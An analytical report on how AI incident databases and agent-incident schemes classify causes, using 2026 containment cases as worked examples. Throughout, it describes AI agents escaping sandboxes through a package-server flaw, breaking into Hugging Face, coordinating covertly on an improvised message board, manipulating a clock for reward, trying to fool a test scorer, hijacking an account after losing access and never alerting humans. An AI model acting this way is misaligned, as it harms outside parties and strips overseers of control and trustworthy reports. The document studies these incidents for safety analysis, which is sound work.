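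Paeth and colleagues mostly propose ways to record doubt openly. Editors can group near-identical events as "variants" of a known incident, and specialists can keep separate databases for particular types of harm. Annotators can attach the supporting passage and their reasons, and mark a cause as known or potential so that others can change the label later. CSET found that clearer definitions and worked examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

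### How far coders agree

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the most direct test of machine coding, though it covered only ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded the incidents from the database's reports, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Eight language models coded the same incidents. The test measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

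For entity, intent and timing, the study measured agreement as the simple percentage of matching codes. Every model "comfortably" beat the human baseline, which was how often the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion. MIT concluded that machine coding can approach the reliability of expert review. The result is encouraging, but there are three reasons not to rely heavily on it to determine who caused a containment incident.

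- **The comparison favours the models.** MIT scored the models against the consensus and the reviewers against each other. Suppose the reviewers matched on 20 of 30 codes and then settled the other ten evenly, five in each reviewer's favour. Each reviewer would match the consensus on 25 codes, and so would also beat the human baseline comfortably.
- **Some of the agreement comes free.** Almost every incident is post-deployment. Two coders who ignored the reports and assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the 988 coded incidents, would still agree on about 94% of timing codes, 58% of entity codes and 50% of intent codes. That is 67% overall. The ten test incidents had a different mix, so the figure is only a rough guide.
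- **Agreement is not accuracy.** The reviewers could use nothing but the reports. If every article omitted an open network connection, two people and eight models could all agree on the wrong cause.

The sample was also too small to include many unusual cases. MIT plans to run a larger study and recode the whole database. MIT found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the eight models. It gave the same code on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Switching models could therefore change some trends in the data even if the incidents stayed the same.

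### How the databases recorded the crossings of July and August 2026

The AI Incident Database has one record for the intrusion by OpenAI models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The record, *Incident 1604* (2026), draws on 12 reports. It describes how the models found a vulnerability in a package-registry proxy, the software through which their sandbox fetched code, and then went beyond the sandbox's network limits. It lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and, alongside Hugging Face, a harmed party. The editor's notes give a dated timeline and mark some of the agents' attempted actions as unconfirmed.

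Three consecutive records, 1627 to 1629, cover the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In one, a Claude model published a malicious software package during a security test. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) lists both Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that provided the environment, as deployers. Anthropic had not said when the event happened, so the editor used the date of disclosure, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. A plot of these records by date will therefore show a cluster on the day Anthropic announced the incidents, not on the days they happened.

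Most of the record's 16 reports are news stories about Anthropic's own post, so they are not independent evidence of what happened. The description leaves out the misconfigured network, so someone who compared only the descriptions of 1604 and 1628 would learn that OpenAI's models got through a flaw, but not that Anthropic's model had an open path. Neither public page shows a coding for cause or intent.

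The OECD's monitor split the Hugging Face intrusion across several entries. At least seven, from 21 July to 27 August, name the company, and their explanations of the cause vary:

- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) refers to the AI system's "malfunction during testing".
- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) refers to "malfunction and unauthorized use".
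- *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) refers to "misuse and malfunction", and dates the event to 22 July instead of 11 to 13 July.
- *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) connects an escape to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding agent, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

The OECD's definition of an incident includes the words "malfunction" and "use", so the models that wrote these explanations were probably fitting each story to the definition rather than determining its cause. The same seems true of OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which describes the Anthropic incidents as a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments". This treats a human error as a fault in the AI.

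Two entries from 10 August show how much the wording of articles can affect the label. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, which covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, is labelled an "incident". The stated reason is that the models carried out intrusions and tried to plant malware, which harmed property and organisations' security, and that unauthorised access and attempted harm are enough even where an attack did no damage. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* covers overlapping events at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its summary reports cybersecurity breaches, but it is labelled a "hazard" on the ground that "no realized harm or incident is described".

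The hazard entry is inconsistent, since it also lists economic and reputational harm. The most likely explanation is that the monitor produces the label and the summary in separate steps. The reason given for the label concerns an article about the dangers of AI and the need for regulation, which might mention the intrusions only in passing. The reasoning in the incident entry is not quite sound either. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, so attempted harm alone should not qualify an event as an incident, though the unauthorised access arguably harmed the companies' property. An accurate count of containment failures therefore depends on reading the entries and merging those that describe the same event.

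### Coding the package-publishing incident

Incident 1628 is a good test of the MIT fields because its facts are unusually clear. Even so, most of the possible codes are defensible. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on a real public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it.

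| Field and code | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | The model decided to build and publish the package, and nobody told it to use that method | It was following an instruction to attack, with false information about the network |
| Entity: human | People left the connection open and told the model that it was closed | Another model might have stopped before publishing |
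| Entity: other | The definition allows for ambiguous cases | It throws away what is known about both parties |
| Intent: unintentional | Neither company wanted to harm outsiders, and the model had concluded that the registry was simulated | The model built the package to compromise whoever installed it |
| Intent: intentional | Compromising a machine was the expected result of the model's plan | Compromising a real company's machine was not |
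| Timing: pre-deployment | Testers were using the model, not ordinary customers | The harm occurred on the live internet |
| Timing: post-deployment | The database itself lists two deployers | MIT counts a system as deployed when end users have it, not just developers |

"Pre-deployment" is the better code for timing. "Unintentional" is probably the better code for intent, though a coder who judges the act by the model's immediate plan could fairly disagree. For entity, the cases for "human" and "AI" are almost equally strong. Anthropic calls its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, which supports "human". But it also says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, which supports "AI". Anthropic has a stake in the first judgement, since a faulty test set-up is easier to fix than a faulty model.

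A fair summary of the event is that the testers left the network open and the model then did more than it should have. The three fields cannot record both parts because they allow only one entity and one intent per incident. "Human, unintentional" covers the open network but omits the model's conduct. "AI, unintentional" does the reverse, and "AI, intentional" suggests that the model set out to attack a real company.

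Letting coders select several categories would not solve the problem. An incident marked "human and AI" and "unintentional and intentional" could involve careless testers and a model that knowingly overstepped, or malicious testers and a model that made a mistake. MIT has suggested scoring the relevance of every category instead of choosing one, but a score of 60 for AI and 40 for human would still not show which party acted intentionally. Each party needs its own entry for intent, and the record also has to show that the open network made the model's action possible.

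Whether a model went "too far" is harder still to record, because it depends on what the model had been told and what it noticed. Early in the run, Claude reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. In another of the three incidents, an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while in the remaining one a newer research model recognised the same thing and stopped. Despite these differences, a coder could reasonably give all three incidents the codes "AI, unintentional, pre-deployment".

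## Coding schemes made for AI agents

Researchers published several coding schemes for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Between them, these schemes add fields that the general databases lack: the agent's tools, what triggered the event, the safeguards in the agent's way and signs of what the agent knew.

### The agent's role and the trigger

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' own disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a link to a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. A human curator then fills in fields of five kinds:

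- architecture: the type of agent, its capabilities, and how far it acted on its own in the event
- mechanism: what triggered the event, such as planted text or a malicious component
- control: which safeguards the source mentions, and whether anything got past them
- agency: the part the AI system played
- outcome: whether a real party suffered harm, or someone only showed that harm was possible

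If the source does not establish a fact, the curator marks it as missing. Agency has four possible values.

| Agency | Meaning | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system took the decisive step, with no human choice in between | 380 | 124 |
| AI as target | Someone attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 |
| Human acted on output | A person did the harm by relying on what the system produced | 36 | 31 |
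| Elicitation only | Someone merely drew a response from the model | 2 | 0 |

The value "agent acted" also covers a hijacked agent that follows planted text, so it does not mean that the model chose freely. The agent acted in all four of the parcel company histories. The trigger field separates some of them because it has separate values for planted text, misuse and an agent that acts without an adversary. The MIT fields do not make these distinctions.

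The broken filter and the open network still look alike, because in both cases the agent acted without an adversary. Only the control fields could distinguish them, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not show how the controls performed. The registry has no trigger value for operator misconfiguration, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. A reader can therefore often tell whether an outsider redirected the agent, but can seldom tell whether the operator's setup allowed the incident.

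### The records that would settle the cause

An investigator with access to the operator could find that out. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for such investigations, with three types of causal factor. One type includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every task.

| Type of factor | What it covers | Records that help to test it | At the parcel company |
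|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, the harness | System prompt, harness logs, technical documentation, change logs | A harness that passes web pages to the model unscreened |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information the agent received | User's instructions, outside material the agent read, the tools' permissions and errors | The open connection, or the planted page |
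| Cognitive error | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | The model's reasoning and actions | Taking a real server for a practice one |

The model's reasoning and actions help test all three types but are the main evidence for cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws visible in an agent's output, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. Even so, their categories come close to the distinction between a mistake and misalignment. An agent that mistakes the parcel company's server for a practice target has failed in understanding, while one that recognises the server as real and copies the records anyway has failed in decision-making.

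Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked example. This flaw let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a crafted email. The system factor was a harness that neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. The contextual factor was that an attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot read. Ezell and colleagues could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To decide between these, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and its reasoning. To check the fix, they would also need documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the patch.

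Of the schemes described here, the one by Ezell and colleagues best separates what the operator made possible from what the model did. An analyst can record the open connection as a contextual factor and the agent's step as a cognitive error, without deciding which was the single cause. The scheme covers management less well than HFACS, which has two levels for supervisors and organisations. It has no separate category for a firm that never required anyone to check the connection.

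The framework also depends on the records that survive. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. If one of these customers discovers a crossing months later, the record of the agent's reasoning that would distinguish a mistake from misalignment may be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where agents handle money, accounts or other sensitive tasks.

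### What the agent knew and what it hid

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, collected incidents for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each one on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. A METR progress report (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox and using an exploit to reach the internet as examples of overreach, and lying to users and erasing evidence as examples of deception.

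Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active human investigation or to an attempt to shut the agent down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier. It considers how hard the same overreach would have been for a human, and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

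METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. Its summary does not divide the other 19 between the two scales. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident.

Whether an incident qualifies depends mostly on the word "knowingly". Anthropic's older model, which recognised that its target was real and carried on, would probably qualify, but the model that published a malicious package after concluding that the internet was simulated probably would not. METR's collection therefore consists of cases where the model chose to cross a boundary, as far as anyone can tell from the transcripts. The scores do not show whether the operator had left access open, so an agent that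 used open access and one that broke through a security control could both appear under overreach.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for similar conduct in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They worked in four steps:

1. Collect posts that mention AI, contain a term for scheming or a reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
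2. Use a cheap language model to discard posts that are clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its screenshots and score the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5.
4. Merge posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of misalignment, covertness or both, and a "scheming-related" explanation must be more plausible than innocent ones. The model was prompted to choose the lower score when in doubt and to give lower scores to jailbreaks, misuse by users and ordinary errors. In one incident, OpenAI's coding agent noted in its reasoning that it was in a read-only sandbox, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. In another, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting.

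Both are model-initiated crossings, but the rest of the collection is more mixed. One agent misread an instruction to clear a cache and erased a user's drive, which looks like a mistake. A stranger persuaded another agent to hand over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency, which is closer to hijacking. The mix is partly due to the definition. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they count an incident as scheming-related if it is either covert or misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores a "stop" command is included. The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi complained that the report's language was "doing the heavy lifting instead of its data", and the complaint seems fair when applied to the word "scheming".

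Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is inherently blurred, and that it is hard to verify whether the more severe harms result from strategic scheming. They also advise extra caution when the evidence for an incident is mainly a chain of thought, because written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

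### Overlapping categories and disagreement between coders

Some of this blurring comes from how the categories are designed. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident categories can cover everything without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative. The agent schemes mostly accept overlap. Kumar and colleagues also tag their records with a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 carry more than one tag. A sandbox escape falls under "unexpected code execution" and may also fall under "rogue agents". Ezell and colleagues allow a factor to count as both a system factor and a contextual one if that helps someone find a repair.

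Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago, but that constant revision makes it impossible to compare one year with the next. Nearly a quarter of the registry's records already list their trigger as "other", and an incident caused by a setting the operator forgot might well be coded the same way.

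Official reporting forms also differ in whether they use open questions or set categories. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. Under the OECD's proposed framework, reporters mark whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as human error and intentional misuse. The OECD's form would suit an open-network case better, since a reporter could enter the tester's error and the model's contribution separately. Free-text answers might be safer in the first days, when the operator may not yet know that the network was open.

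There is little evidence on whether two people would code an agent incident the same way. A second reviewer checked all 487 of the registry's records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly do not report an agreement figure. They flagged the agency value as debatable in 113 records. Without these, the share of agent-acted records with actual harm falls from 33% to 32%. If the flagged records were instead recoded to make the share as low or as high as possible, it would range from 27% to 42%.

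METR has published its rubric, prompts and scores, so outsiders could recode the incidents. They would probably agree more easily on whether an agent overreached than on whether it did so "knowingly". Repeating the ranking with another developer's model would also be useful, because Claude Opus 4.7 did the ranking and seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's own report on that model. Ezell and colleagues present their categories as a source of hypotheses and have not tested them with a panel of coders. The EchoLeak case suggests that coders with only public information would often disagree about the cognitive error.

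Only Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement. Two experts scored 52 posts and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. Both figures are good, and much better than the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers reached on severity. But the 52 posts were deliberately chosen to include both examples and non-examples, while fewer than 1 in 200 of the posts screened in the real data scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly accepted just one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 reports would be false. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low.

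The total also depends heavily on the threshold of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a coder who scored every incident one point lower would have counted only 182. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

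### Counts without a denominator

These collections cannot be used to calculate incident rates, however accurately the incidents are coded, because public posts and voluntary disclosures do not include a denominator, such as the number of agent runs in which a crossing could have happened. They also over-represent those who choose to publish.

The overall percentage of registry records that involve actual harm mostly reflects the mix of sources. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none with actual harm, and without them the share rises to 31%. Across the full registry, researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports account for 285 records but only five cases of harm, while attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary account for 202 records and 179 cases.

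Harm occurred in 54% of the records involving fully autonomous agents, but in only 8% of those where a human had to approve the agent's steps. All but two of the approval records come from demonstrations and vulnerability reports, where harm is rare whatever the agent's autonomy, so the difference is not good evidence that approval prevents harm.

Kumar and colleagues agree that their data cannot show how often agents fail or which vendor is safest. Their employer sells agent-security products, which makes this admission more convincing, though that commercial interest may still have influenced what they collected. They propose using the registry to find gaps in safety tests. For example, InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases, consists entirely of attacks through planted text, while the registry has 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of them harmful. An agent could therefore pass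 every InjecAgent case and still go out through an open network connection unprompted.

METR's collection is selective in a different way. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing those that seemed most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects its openness more than its models' behaviour. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the incidents more natural, but METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld far more severe ones.

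Shaffer Shane and colleagues also concede that they cannot estimate how prone models are to scheming, because they do not know how many interactions passed without incident. They argue that a count can still reveal a trend. They found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7, and the number with a negative reaction to AI by a factor of 1.3. They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A sudden cluster of reports is worth investigating even if not every report can be verified.

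The comparison with other posts makes it less likely that the rise came only from more talk about AI, but it does not account for growth in agent use. Several popular agent products came out during those five months, and if the number of agent runs also grew fivefold, each run was no more likely to go wrong than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention this possibility, along with changes in what people choose to report.

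Later figures from the Centre's observatory have the same limits. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that by August the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year, most of them posted by software developers. The observatory thinks this is an undercount, because someone has to notice an incident and then post about it. It recorded over 300 in July, nearly double the number in June. If the method had not changed, June's count was well below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March, so the monthly count has not risen steadily.

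Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved question for failures that recur or affect many users of one model. The registry uses one record for a whole attack campaign. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of the observatory's July cases in a single entry, so over 300 incidents in the observatory's collection count as one in the OECD's.

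Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to ask about trends without relying on raw counts. Simon Mylius, who worked on the Centre's count, is also one of their team. Their SORT framework requires the analyst to name a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The analyst then estimates harm (H) and exposure (E) separately for two periods and compares their growth:

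change in harm per exposure = (H₂ / H₁) / (E₂ / E₁)

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by about 44%, to (4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4), or about 0.56, of its 2024 level. They call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for errors in the estimates, they gave that label a probability of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable".

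SORT accepts "unclassifiable" as a legitimate result, and it classified cyberattacks this way because attackers do not announce their attempts. Some containment questions should be easier to classify. For example, an analyst could ask how many of each quarter's agent runs in security tests meant to be offline involved the agent acting, unasked, on an outside machine. SORT does not identify who chose the step, but the word "unasked" includes that distinction in the definition of the risk event, and the analyst could count runs with an open network separately. Developers and their testing contractors already know how many such runs they carry out, so they could publish the denominator.

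## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion in three accounts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Over six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published an account, and each had access to different evidence. Anyone classifying the incident as the accounts came out would have had to change the codes more than once.

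### An attack by an unknown party

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". A malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models.

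The evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it contained. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The log showed what the attacker had done, and the many short-lived sandboxes suggested an automated system, but the log didn't show who had started that system or why.

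Hugging Face wrote that the attacker could have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Either explanation implied a person with hostile aims, and the company reported the incident to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) compared the intrusion with earlier attacks that had used AI to write code or phishing emails.

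On this evidence, a coder would have recorded the incident as hacking by an external actor in VERIS, and as a malicious action under the EU's root-cause classes. The VERIS entries are still defensible from Hugging Face's perspective, because the agents came from outside and got past its safeguards. The EU class is now harder to defend, because no person is known to have intended an attack.

### An evaluation accident

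OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials in its research environment, but nothing in the alert linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

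Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed these events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and named this exchange as a favourite detail. OpenAI's first public statement said only that its security team discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but attributing the activity depended on comparing the two companies' records.

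OpenAI (2026) published that statement on 21 July. It said that the intruders were OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only to an internal server for installing software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that server and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test's solutions.

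The incident now looked like the broken filter in the parcel company example, because the models had gone through a technical barrier without being asked to. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

Much was still missing, however. Fortune (2026) contrasted the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own post. OpenAI also revised a detail that affects how readers see the risk. On 21 July it referred to a "pre-release model", but a week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release.

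### An episode that began in training

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August puts the start of events earlier, in the spring. Many agents in training and testing shared a package server that OpenAI ran internally using JFrog's Artifactory software. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as an improvised message board.

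The agents could create the message board without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files. The message board was therefore an open-path crossing of the rule that most agents should work alone. By 26 May, however, agents had exploited a vulnerability in the server to get access to the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to notice:

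- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July:** heavy agent activity made the server unavailable. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control, and they rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages.
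- **7 July:** cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July outage were not aware of the message board or its significance. Some of their colleagues had known about it for weeks.

On 8 July, agents regained internet access through another flaw in the server and started a new message board. The next day they took control of a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left reachable online, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a crafted dataset that made a Hugging Face machine leak its own secrets, and by the afternoon agents were running commands there.

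Within 13 hours of that first command, they had administrator-level access to several clusters. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents also went on to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained control of a research cluster on 19 July. This activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the intrusion.

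OpenAI also searched the training records for earlier signs of the same conduct. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. Probing of this kind became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal research model, the main model in the intrusion. Repairing the server would therefore leave a second cause in place, the tendency to probe that training had reinforced.

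OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, calls the incident a "warning shot". "Evaluation accident" still fairly describes the week in July but leaves out two months of similar conduct and a decision to restart the tests.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done and written (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

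OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last question. None of the seven questions is about what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which METR had included in an earlier proposal for such investigations.

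The first transcripts that OpenAI supplied were a poor basis for general conclusions. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and were able to find the agent behind 99 of them. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches, often because the agent's environment had reset.

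The investigators could read only a small part of this material because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

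OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. The investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their judgement in drafting and negotiating the text, but not their main findings.

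It is reasonable to criticize these terms, but they do not make the report a public relations exercise. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out, and the final report includes a finding about altered records that OpenAI's own report contradicts. The more serious limitation is that the outside check covers only the agents' conduct, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about what its staff did.

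### What the agents did and wrote

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Although they were supposed to work in isolation, about 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents already established on the board took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

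Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Many of those that did had tasks they could not complete, because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the software. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and found 198 out of 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

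Agents used the board to divide the work. Some issued assignments, some searched for credentials, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. They developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, but sometimes ignored those conventions.

The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The evidence about what they knew comes from their written reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

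This is strong evidence about the agents quoted and weaker evidence about all 700. The check on whether agents understood they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts from the early set, which OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. It supports saying that agents often recognised the limit, but it cannot show what share did.

A few agents behaved differently. One identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that refused to join. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset through the hijacked Modal application, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. No agent alerted a human, and a scan of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell.

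### From stealing answers to understanding the scorer

In its July statement, OpenAI said the motive was to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts suggest a less direct motive. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not trust this shortcut because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts for the method they had used. Many therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

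The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
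| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

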